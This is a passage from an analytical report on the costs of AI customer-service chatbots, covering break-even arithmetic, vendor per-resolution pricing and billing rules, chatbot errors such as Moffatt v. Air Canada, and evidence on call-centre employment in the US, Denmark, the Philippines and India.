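The random test cannot show the effect on waiting times, because both groups of callers join the same queue. To measure that effect, the company has to compare the whole call centre before and after the bot is introduced, ideally alongside a similar centre without one. The comparison should cover the same hours of the day and the same season, and include customers who hang up. If staff hours fall by 12% but the average wait rises from one minute to five, part of the saving comes from making customers wait longer.

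Overtime can also hide a shortage of staff. Suppose the company cuts scheduled hours from 1,200 to 1,056 per 10,000 callers, but workers then work 60 hours of overtime at one and a half times normal pay. The overtime costs as much as 90 normal hours, so the company saves 54 hours of normal pay instead of 144.

A company that is unsure of its forecast can leave vacancies unfilled for a few months before making anyone redundant. If waiting times or overtime rise, it can start hiring again without having dismissed experienced people. Salesforce says it reduced its support team partly by not replacing people who left.

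## What a resolved query costs

Cutting support jobs saves money only if the software costs less than the work it replaces. In 2026, four large sellers list prices between $0.50 and $2 for each query their software resolves, while the average phone call to an American contact centre costs $7.20. However, some of the queries a company pays for come back to its workers, and a worker in India may cost only about $1 a call.

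### When a chatbot pays for itself

The comparison needs five figures:

- a is the cost of the AI per conversation, such as the seller's charge.
- f is the fixed cost per conversation. It covers integration, upkeep and monitoring, divided by the number of conversations.
- e is the expected cost of errors per conversation, or the chance of an error multiplied by what it costs.
- h is the cost of having a worker handle a query.
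- s is the share of conversations that the chatbot lastingly resolves, so that no worker has to deal with them.

Without a chatbot, each query costs h. With one, the company pays a + f + e for every conversation, plus h for the share that still needs a worker. The average cost is then a + f + e + (1 − s) × h, which is less than h when:

a + f + e < s × h

The break-even value of s is therefore (a + f + e) ÷ h. Suppose a is $0.60, f is $0.40 and e is $0.20, for a total of $1.20. The chatbot has to resolve 40% of conversations to pay for itself against an offshore worker who costs $3 per query, but only 15% against a domestic worker who costs $8. If it resolves 45%, the company saves $0.15 per conversation in the offshore case and $2.40 in the domestic one.

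Small companies find it harder to save money with a chatbot because they spread the fixed cost over fewer conversations. The $0.40 could come from spending $80,000 a year on 200,000 conversations. With 20,000 conversations, the same spending comes to $4 each, which brings the total to $4.80. The chatbot would then have to resolve more than 60% of conversations to cost less than the $8 worker, and it could never cost less than the $3 one.

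The queries that a chatbot resolves are also usually ones that workers could handle faster than average. In the earlier call-centre example, these queries took workers 4.5 minutes, compared with an average of 6, so each one resolved by the chatbot saved only three-quarters of the average cost. That raises the break-even shares from 40% to 53% and from 15% to 20%.

### What a worker costs

Published figures for h vary widely, even within one country. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2026), which draws on surveys of 207 American organisations, puts the average inbound call at $7.20. That is 47% more than an email (implying about $4.90) and 23% more than a web chat (about $5.85). Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives a median of $13.50 for contacts that workers handle, against $1.84 for self-service. The two firms may have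 surveyed different kinds of company or counted different overheads, so a buyer should calculate its own figure, leaving out costs such as rent that will not fall when the chatbot takes some of the calls.

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) collected prices from industry guides, many of them by companies that sell outsourcing or voice software. A worker in India costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including salary, infrastructure, management and idle time. Professionally managed voice software costs 4 to 9 rupees a minute. At the paper's exchange rate of 85 rupees to the dollar, a six-minute call costs $0.56 to $1.41 with a worker and $0.28 to $0.64 with software.

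Ravindran and colleagues write that a worker costs four to five times as much as the software. Their ranges give that ratio only when the most expensive workers are compared with the cheapest managed software. At the midpoints of those ranges, a worker costs about twice as much, and the software has to resolve 46% of calls to break even, before allowing for errors. The paper also lists software at 0.4 to 2 rupees a minute, but that price excludes integration, support and escalation.

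### Paying per conversation, per action or per resolution

Under per-conversation pricing, the company pays for every chat, whether or not the software helps. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists this option at $2.

In May 2025, Salesforce (2025) added a price of $0.10 per action, meaning a single step such as retrieving an order. In the company's example, a "Where is my order?" request takes two actions and costs $0.20. Changing a reservation by phone takes four voice actions at $0.15 each, or $0.60. A written chat would need more than 20 actions before the $2 flat price became cheaper. However, the business using the chatbot also pays for actions that don't help resolve the request, so a chatbot that repeats a failed lookup costs more than one that succeeds the first time.

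Per-resolution pricing has spread quickly in 2026. In April, HubSpot, which sells marketing and support software, switched from $1 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. It reports that its agent resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, the average charge per conversation falls from $1 to about 33 cents. In July, Salesforce launched a ready-made Help Agent at $2 per resolution and reported that Agentforce had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. A client with the same rate would pay an average of $1.40 per conversation, 30% less than at a flat $2 per conversation. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* lists $0.99 per outcome, and Zendesk lists $1.50.

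The table compares these prices using the invented day from the start of the report, which had 100 conversations. The seller counted 60 of them as resolved, and 45 of those resolutions lasted. The table assumes that every seller would count the same 60, although their rules differ.

| How the seller charges | Bill for the day | Cost per billed or claimed resolution | Cost per lasting resolution |
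| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 per conversation (Salesforce) | $200.00 | $3.33 | $4.44 |
| $0.10 per action, two actions each (Salesforce) | $20.00 | $0.33 | $0.44 |
| $0.50 per resolution (HubSpot) | $30.00 | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| $0.99 per resolution (Fin) | $59.40 | $0.99 | $1.32 |
| $1.50 per resolution (Zendesk) | $90.00 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| $2 per resolution (Salesforce) | $120.00 | $2.00 | $2.67 |

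These are list prices, and large buyers can often negotiate. Small buyers may pay more than the advertised price per resolution. Fin sells a base plan at $49 a month that includes 50 resolutions, and unused ones lapse. A company with five resolutions in a month therefore pays $9.80 for each. Fin's own helpdesk software costs at least another $29 a month for each worker who uses it.

### When the bill exceeds the value

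A resolution is worth the cost of the human work it avoids. If each billed resolution costs $2 and a worker costs $3 per query, at least two-thirds of the billed resolutions have to last for the company to break even. On the invented day, 45 of the 60 lasted, or three-quarters, so the company paid $120 to avoid $135 of work. If only 35 had lasted, it would have avoided $105 of work, less than it paid.

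The next table shows what share of billed resolutions must stay resolved for the company to recover the seller's charge. Counting fixed costs and errors would raise every figure.

| Worker's cost per query | HubSpot, $0.50 | Fin, $0.99 | Zendesk, $1.50 | Salesforce, $2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About $1 (six-minute call in India) | 50% | 99% | Never recovers it | Never recovers it |
| $3 (offshore worker in the example) | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
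| $5.85 (American web chat) | 9% | 17% | 26% | 34% |
| $7.20 (American phone call) | 7% | 14% | 21% | 28% |

American companies with domestic staff therefore have a wide margin, even if many customers come back. For a company that already uses inexpensive workers in India, some of these list prices are higher than the cost of the labour the chatbot would replace, so the company would need a discount or would have to build its own software.

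### What each seller bills for

If a customer doesn't reply to Fin for 24 hours, Intercom counts the query as resolved and charges for it. A later reply from a worker does not cancel the charge. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest asked why a worker would write to a customer in the same chat if not to solve the problem. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told an audience that such replies would prevent a charge. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a profile by Stripe, the payments company that runs Intercom's billing, also contradicts Fin's rules by saying that the charge applies only when a customer confirms that the answer helped.

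Salesforce advertises that it does not charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but its detailed rule is less generous. Prasad Raje, the executive responsible, explained the rule to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Salesforce bills for a chat with at least two turns of messages if the customer's last feedback is not explicitly negative and the customer does not ask for a person. It can still bill if the customer asks for a person but ends with explicitly positive feedback. Salesforce counts silence as success after two hours in a written chat or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

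HubSpot waits 72 hours before counting a chat as resolved, which gives customers more time to ask for help. But according to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, only a handover that the customer triggers prevents a charge. If the company assigns the chat to a worker, HubSpot can still count it as resolved. Complaints that arrive after the 72 hours do not change whether the chat counts as resolved.

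Zendesk bills only for resolutions that a language model has verified. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* explains that the check in its advanced chat product runs two hours after the first message by default, so it cannot account for a customer who returns the next day. Zendesk also treats one person's visits through different channels as separate, so someone who asks the same question by chat and then by email could generate two charges. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar check and also excludes any conversation that creates a task for the company's staff.

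A seller that charges per resolution earns nothing when a customer reaches a worker, unless it also bills for some handovers, as Fin does. This pricing gives the seller a reason to build good software, but also to make workers harder to reach. Salesforce's own agent frustrated people who wanted a person in some early chats. A seller charging per resolution could have billed for some of those chats.

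Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over what counts as a resolved query. A buyer can reduce this by writing its own definition into the contract, such as no further contact about the same issue through any channel within seven days. The buyer would then need to share its phone and email records with the seller, or have an auditor check a random sample of billed chats against those records.

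### Gartner's forecast of more than $3 per resolution

In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive and AI companies to raise subsidised prices to make a profit. It also expects harder tasks to require expensive specialists and more tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for.

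Fisher (2026) reports in *AI's Broken Promise* that, according to Gartner analyst Patrick Quinlan, current prices would have to rise once AI companies try to become profitable. By some estimates, Fisher writes, those companies subsidise their services by up to 90%, and new models can use three to ten times as many tokens for a similar conversation. Software that takes several steps also calls the model repeatedly. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for AI programming tools, puts a single task at 5 to 30 calls, each of which sends the accumulated history again.

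But model fees start very low. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) calculates that software for booking medical appointments costs 3.24 cents per booking, including 2.2 cents for the model, compared with 75 cents for a human receptionist. On the most extreme estimates, the AI company has been covering 90% of the cost of running the model, and a newer model would use ten times as many tokens. Ending the subsidy would raise the model fee to 22 cents per booking, and the extra tokens would then raise it to $2.20.

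Companies can also choose cheaper models. *RAILS* (2026) estimates that sorting 100,000 support tickets by topic costs $1.08 with Amazon's Nova Lite and $59.16 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kind of tasks people are paid to do in online experiments. One model reached 78% accuracy at 3 cents per task, while the best models reached 82.5% at just under 25 cents.

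Neither paper tested conversations with customers. The cheapest model can also cost more overall once its errors are counted. Suppose every error in the second example sends a customer to a worker. The better models cost about 22 cents more per task but prevent 4.5 errors per 100 tasks. If a worker costs $8 per error, that saves 36 cents per task, which more than covers the extra cost. At $3 per error, it saves only 13.5 cents, which does not.

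The forecast depends more on fixed costs and sellers' margins than on the price of tokens. Quinlan told Fisher that buyers overlook the total cost of ownership. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists spending on monitoring, compliance, repeated tuning and a human fallback. If these came to $0.40 per conversation, as in the earlier example, the company on the invented day would pay $3.56 per lasting resolution with Salesforce's Help Agent and $1.56 with HubSpot's. Some buyers may therefore already pay more than $3, while others may still pay well below that in 2030. Gartner's announcement does not show which costs Gartner counted or how it reached the figure.

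Sellers' prices have so far moved in the opposite direction. If their published resolution rates are right, HubSpot and Salesforce charge less per conversation than they did a year ago. Fin has charged $0.99 since 2023. These prices may also be subsidised, and competition could weaken. Salesforce plans to buy Fin, which would put the $2 and $0.99 products under one owner.

A cost of $3 would matter mainly to companies that use offshore workers, since it would still be less than half the price of an average American phone call. The offshore figure may also be too low, because Clark notes that estimates below $3 often leave out management, training, quality checks and staff turnover. Matt Nalley, who works for an outsourcing company and so has an interest in selling human labour, told Clark that AI will almost always be cheaper for simple, repeatable requests.

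### More money for AI, but little proof of savings

In April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 heads of customer service and support. Their AI spending had risen by 38%, while their total budgets had grown by 2%. Kim Hedlin, a Gartner analyst, said that leaders were moving money from labour and overheads to technology.

How much money companies moved from other spending to AI depends on AI's initial share of the budget, which the announcement does not give. If AI took 5% of a $100 budget, a 38% rise would cost $1.90, and the $2 budget increase would cover it. If AI took 10%, the rise would cost $3.80, and the company would have to cut $1.80 from everything else. The survey shows what companies bought, and companies may have cut labour spending before they knew whether the software could do the work.

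Gartner has also made optimistic forecasts, two of which Ravindran and colleagues cite. In 2022, it predicted that conversational AI would reduce contact centres' labour costs by $80 billion worldwide in 2026. If each worker cost $20,000 a year, a figure made up for illustration, that would be the annual cost of four million people. In 2025, it predicted that AI agents would cut operating costs by about 30% by 2029.

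Nobody can properly check the $80 billion, although 2026 is almost over. Company accounts record what firms spent on workers, not what they would have spent without AI, and no worldwide accounts cover contact centres alone. Klarna publishes its service costs, but even there outsiders cannot test the $60 million saving it has claimed. A rise in automation is easier to observe. ContactBabel reports that 18% of American web chats now involve no worker, up from 6% in 2020, but some of those customers might not have contacted a worker otherwise.

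### Wrong answers and the right to reach a person

A wrong answer can cost far more than the conversation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered the advice the airline's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrote that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

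Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that a company would be unwise to count on a different result elsewhere.

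If one conversation in 10,000 led to a payment of that size, it would add about 8 Canadian cents to e. At one in 1,000, it would add 81 cents, more than HubSpot charges for a resolution. Most customers who get a wrong answer never sue, but the company may still have to refund them or pay staff to sort out the problem. Workers make mistakes too, so e should include only the errors the chatbot adds, and it is negative if the chatbot makes fewer errors than the workers did.

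Laws that guarantee access to a person can also reduce the saving. EU Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, has applied since June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, the directive gives consumers a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A bank that sells loans online therefore needs trained staff available, even if its software could answer most questions.

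Gartner predicts that rules of this kind will increase the volume of service that workers handle by 30% by 2028, because customers will ask for a person by default. The figure is very uncertain because many countries have not passed such laws. In the earlier call-centre example, workers would receive 45 more calls an hour on top of the current 150. If these were all simple 4.5-minute calls that the chatbot used to resolve, the workers' load would rise by 18%, and the chatbot would lose 30% of its resolutions. The company would pay less to a seller that charges per resolution, but its fixed costs would stay the same.

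### What customers pay in time, and when they leave

The company's accounts do not include the time customers spend on a chatbot that fails. ContactBabel found that 25% of callers had already tried and failed to solve their problem online, though this includes websites as well as chatbots. On the invented day, 55 of the 100 customers got no lasting resolution from the software. If each lost five minutes and valued their time at $15 an hour, the total loss was about $69, more than Fin would have charged for the whole day.

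The other 45 may have gained more time than the rest lost. If each saved nine minutes, the difference Klarna reported between its workers and its chatbot, they saved 405 minutes in total, against a loss of 275. Customers as a group would then have saved time, even though those with difficult problems lost some. A company can reduce their losses by letting customers reach a worker as soon as the chatbot gets stuck.

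Some dissatisfied customers leave, and the company loses their future purchases. Suppose one conversation in 200 drives away a customer who would have brought in $100 of profit. That adds $0.50 per conversation, raising the cost in the original example from $1.20 to $1.70. To break even with the $3 worker, the chatbot has to resolve 57% of conversations instead of 40%. To break even with the $8 worker, it has to resolve 21% instead of 15%.

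Customer service is a minor expense for most companies, so a small change in sales can outweigh what a chatbot saves. Median spending on it was 0.7% of revenue in Gartner's 2024 benchmarks. A company that cut this by a fifth would save 0.14% of revenue. If it earned 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, a 0.7% fall in sales would cancel the entire saving. Better service could also raise sales enough to justify a chatbot that saves nothing on labour. The company could find out which happens by running the random test described earlier and also comparing what both groups of customers spent over the following year.

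## What has happened to customer-service jobs

Customer-service employment has begun to shrink, mostly because companies are hiring fewer people. Worldwide call-centre headcount is about 5% below its 2023 peak. The American total fell by almost 5% in one year, although the Philippines is still adding jobs. AI has probably caused part of the decline, but no study has shown how much.

### Query volume and productivity

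The hours of human work a service desk needs depend on three numbers:

Hours = V × (1 − s) ÷ p

- V is the number of queries.
- s is the share that software lastingly resolves.
- p is the number of remaining queries that a worker handles in an hour.

An AI assistant raises p, and an autonomous agent raises s. The table shows the effect of each on a hypothetical customer-service desk that receives 100,000 queries a month.

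| Situation | Queries reaching workers | Queries per hour | Hours needed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 100,000 | 5 | 20,000 | |
| Assistant raises productivity by 15% | 100,000 | 5.75 | 17,391 | −13% |
| As above, with 15% more queries | 115,000 | 5.75 | 20,000 | 0% |
| Agent resolves a fifth of queries | 80,000 | 5 | 16,000 | −20% |
| As above, but the rest take longer | 80,000 | 4.5 | 17,778 | −11% |

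A 15% gain in productivity, like the one at the software firm's help desk, reduces the hours needed by 13%, because 1 ÷ 1.15 is 0.87. If the number of queries also grows by 15%, the saving disappears. Queries can increase because the company gains customers or because the software makes service easier and so prompts more questions. Some AI work also replaces nobody, as when the retail platform's shopping chatbot answered questions that its workers had never had time for.

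People who expect displacement think companies will mostly use these productivity gains to employ fewer workers, while those who expect augmentation think the same workers will handle more queries, or harder ones. Productivity figures alone are not enough to tell who is right, because the outcome also depends on how much the number of queries grows.

### Shrinking without layoffs

Call centres can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. The help-desk study cited an industry estimate that 60% of call-centre workers leave each year. A company with that turnover could reduce its staff by 13% in two or three months just by not hiring.

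The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* counts 2,666,000 jobs in the occupation in 2025 and projects 141,800 fewer by 2035, or about 14,000 fewer each year. It also projects 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Employers could therefore make the whole reduction by leaving about one vacancy in 20 unfilled.

Layoff counts miss most of this kind of decline because they don't include the people who would otherwise have been hired. It is also hard to tell why a vacancy stayed empty, since companies stop hiring for many reasons besides AI.

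### What service managers report

Gartner has surveyed customer-service leaders about staffing at least twice. The first survey covered 321 leaders in autumn 2025, and Gartner (2025) and Gartner (2026) published different parts of the results. The second covered 275 leaders, and *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported its results in November 2026. Some questions differed between the two surveys.

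| Response | Survey of autumn 2025 | Survey published in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced human staff because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Layoffs | 31% had made or planned them through early 2027 | 20% were using forced reductions |
| Shrinking by other means | 63% through attrition | 45% through a hiring freeze |
| Moving workers to other roles within service | 75% | 71% |

The share of leaders who had reduced staff because of AI barely changed, although samples this small could easily miss a change of five points. In the second survey, organisations that had made such cuts had reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. That is a 3.5% reduction across all respondents if every organisation counts equally (0.21 × 16.7%), or 5.8% if those that cut were twice as large as the others. Neither figure accounts for hiring by the other organisations.

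The 2025 results are hard to reconcile. Only 20% of leaders had reduced staff because of AI, yet 63% were reducing frontline headcount through attrition. The larger figure may include reductions that had only just begun, and some leaders may not have counted an unfilled vacancy as a cut caused by AI. Either way, the 20% figure probably understates how many organisations were reducing headcount.

The best support for augmentation in these surveys is that 55% of leaders in 2025 reported serving more customers with stable staffing. Their output per worker must have risen, unless customers were waiting longer or getting less help. But a stable headcount can also mean that AI did work for which a growing company would otherwise have hired more people.

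Some organisations have rehired after cutting staff. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut customer-service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the November results, 7% of leaders said their organisations had rehired workers after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross told Gibson that these were early signs supporting the prediction. If the 7% all came from the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of that group had already rehired. But the earlier reductions may have had other causes, and the organisations may have rehired fewer people than they cut.

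### Call-centre employment since 2023

The broadest employment figures come from Revelio Labs, an American company that estimates headcounts largely from online professional profiles. Its *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that call-center headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak in figures published in October 2026. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest one. It had not fallen year on year in any earlier quarter since 2009.

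The decline started in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing.

This comparison is some of the best evidence for displacement, because a weak national economy or high interest rates should also have held back other office jobs in the same country. But the comparison does not rule out causes specific to call centres, such as older self-service software. Online profiles may also be less complete in some countries than in others, so jobs that moved abroad could look like jobs that disappeared.

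Workers who leave call centres often do not move into the better-paid office jobs that are still growing. Of those in middle-income countries who take another job, only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Customer-service employment in the United States has fallen faster than the official projection implies. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported from government data that the number of customer-service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. Total employment rose by 0.8% over the same period. That one-year loss was almost as large as the loss of 141,800 jobs the government projects for the occupation between 2025 and 2035.

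The two figures come from different statistical series, and the survey behind the annual figure pools several years of responses, so a change over a single year is uncertain. But if employment kept falling by 4.8% a year, it would be 39% lower after a decade, not the projected 5%. The projection can therefore be right only if the decline slows sharply.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* ranks the projected loss of customer-service jobs third, after cashiers and general office clerks, while total employment is projected to grow by 3.5%. The bureau now rates customer service as having very high exposure to AI, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Web developers have the same rating, but the bureau expects their numbers to grow by nearly 4%. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist with, not whether employers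 will need fewer people.

Job adverts show the same trend as the headcounts. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that American customer-service postings are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above theirs. Pay growth in customer service has also stagnated since May 2025.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

A slowdown in hiring should affect young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds a widening gap for them in records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of the software firm's help desk.

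The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by how much of their work language models could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. This age group's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

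The 19% is therefore a relative gap, and employment in these jobs fell by 11%. The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including software development, so it is not an estimate for customer service. Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from less hiring of young people, with little change in how many left their jobs. People also age out of this group within four years, so it shrinks quickly if employers stop recruiting, even when nobody loses a job.

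Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were a cause, because software that answers customers should reduce hiring more than software that advises workers.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, warns that the data do not prove AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of it began before generative AI was common. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. When the researchers adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results still point in the same direction but depend more on how they do the calculation.

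### Danish employers that adopted AI and those that did not

The payroll study compares occupations but does not show which employers used AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) shows this for Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including customer support, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

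After ChatGPT's launch, total hours worked changed by about the same amount in workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI chatbots as in workplaces that did not. The difference-in-differences estimates rule out a gap of more than 2% by December 2024.

Early-career employment in customer support fell in Denmark, as it did in software development, law and marketing. But the share of early-career workers did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged AI use. The confidence interval excludes an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged AI use, so their adoption could explain a fall of at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) across all workplaces. That is less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

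In the survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, which is strong evidence for augmentation in these occupations.

The result is less informative about autonomous agents. The survey covered chatbots that employees use in their own work, but a company can install an agent that answers customers directly without encouraging its staff to use AI. The data end only two months after Salesforce launched Agentforce on its help site, and the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise. Humlum and Vestergaard also point out that employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI before adopting it. The comparison would miss that effect if both groups of employers stopped hiring.

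### How much job loss could a null result hide?

A study can find no clear effect because there is none or because its estimate is too imprecise to detect one. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculate how much job loss some American studies could have missed. Their benchmark is "full conversion", in which employers use all the time AI saves to reduce employment.

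Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2%. On average, an hour of work with AI therefore saved about 0.36 hours. The researchers model the effect on employment as:

Change in ln(L) = −q × A

- L is employment in an occupation, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- A is the share of the occupation's working time that people spend using AI.
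- q is how strongly employment responds. Full conversion means that q is 0.36.

If people in an occupation use AI for 10% of their time, full conversion lowers employment by about 3.5% (a change of −0.036 in its logarithm).

Meng and Chen then repeated a comparison of occupations more and less exposed to AI, first made by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed group rose by about 1.3% relative to the less exposed group, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.9% to a rise of 7.9%. Full conversion would have meant a fall of roughly 4.5%, which is within that interval. The lower end of the interval corresponds to a q of 0.39, just above the benchmark.

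The null result is therefore consistent with employers having turned all the saved time into fewer jobs, but it does exclude much larger losses, such as a q of 1. Both conclusions depend on the model's assumptions that every occupation responds in the same way and that exposure scores predict how much people actually use AI. The researchers also acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results.

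The Danish bound of 2% on total hours has a similar weakness. The study's calculations use a 35-percentage-point gap in AI use between workplaces that encouraged it and those that didn't, and a saving of about 3% of users' time. Workplaces that encouraged AI use would then have saved only about 1% more time than the others, and could have turned all of it into fewer hours without exceeding the bound. The Danish result for early-career workers is more informative. If only those workers lost jobs, at most about 35% of the saved time became job losses.

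Average AI use across the economy was still low, so even full conversion would have had a small effect. The effect in customer service could be much larger. A 13% cut in service-desk hours, as in the earlier example, should be easy to detect in good data on the occupation. But a study that pools hundreds of occupations could miss it, because stable employment elsewhere would dilute the change.

### The Philippines and India

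The Philippine outsourcing industry was still adding jobs in November, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, many of them answering calls and messages for foreign companies. If AI were already eliminating customer-service jobs on a large scale, the Philippines should be among the first places where the losses appear.

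The Philippine contact-centre sector had grown to 1.68 million workers by June, according to industry association figures reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) gives the increase as 4% in its headline. The association represents the companies, which have an interest in reassuring clients and recruits, but a collapse would be hard to hide in an industry of this size.

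The industry is growing more slowly than it once planned, and its revenue is growing faster than its employment. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) described this pattern in July. The figures below come from Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026).

| Philippine outsourcing industry | Workers | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1.9 million | $40 billion |
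| Forecast for 2026 | 1.96 million | $42.3 billion |
| Target for 2028, set in 2022 | 2.5 million | $59 billion |
| Revised forecast for 2028 | 1.85–2.14 million | $43.3–50.5 billion |

The 2026 forecast implies about 3% more workers and 6% more revenue. The revised 2028 forecast is 360,000 to 650,000 jobs below the original target, and its lower end is below 2025 employment. Jack Madrid, who then led the main industry association, attributed the revision to AI, changes in what clients buy, and foreign competition. Meeting the original target would have required employment to grow nearly 10% a year from 2025, so the industry might have missed it even without AI.

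The Straits Times describes entry-level opportunities as the industry's main challenge. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports that the association has shifted its strategy from adding staff to developing skills. An industry can keep growing while becoming harder to enter if employers want experienced people for more complex work. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to take over tasks that outsourcing workers used to do.

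India shows more signs of a hiring slowdown. Ravindran and colleagues report that the country's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. These firms mostly sell software and technical services, so this is weak evidence about call centres. They also describe voice software taking over password resets, order enquiries and payment reminders, all typical work for a new employee. These examples come from some companies and are not a representative sample.

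Employment can grow even while AI replaces a lot of work. The research firm Cavell, quoted in Human Resources Director, expects the number of contact-centre workers worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. It also estimates that automation will prevent the creation of another 1.9 million jobs. On those figures, employment would grow by 10% instead of 22%, so both people who expect augmentation and people who expect displacement can cite the forecast. It looks optimistic next to Revelio's data, which show that worldwide employment was already falling.

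### Interest rates, the pandemic and offshoring

Companies hire less when borrowing is expensive, and interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. But the gap for young American workers kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive occupations are to rates. Meng and Chen cite a study by Tucker that used government records and found a 12.4% relative decline for workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of that decline to monetary policy. Earlier work by Meng and Chen found similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed, so an ordinary downturn can produce much the same pattern.

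Companies may also have hired too many service workers during the pandemic. Online shopping surged, and retailers and delivery firms hired people to answer customers' questions, so some decline was likely once demand settled. But a simple correction should have returned job postings to about their pre-pandemic level. According to Forrester's figures, they were 10% below that level, while postings across the whole economy were above theirs.

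Offshoring could explain a large part of the decline in American customer-service jobs. The Philippine industry expects to add about 60,000 jobs in 2026. Even if every one replaced an American customer-service job, that would account for less than half of a loss as large as the 130,180 jobs in the year to May 2025, but India, South Africa and other countries take some of this work too. Offshoring is a weaker explanation for the worldwide decline that Revelio reports, because jobs that move abroad should still be in the total.

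Websites, phone menus and mobile apps were taking over simple enquiries long before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists self-service systems and apps, along with newer automation, among the reasons it projects a decline in customer-service jobs. Self-service is the explanation hardest to separate from generative AI, because companies often install both together. For example, a customer rescheduling a delivery may start in an app and finish with a chatbot.

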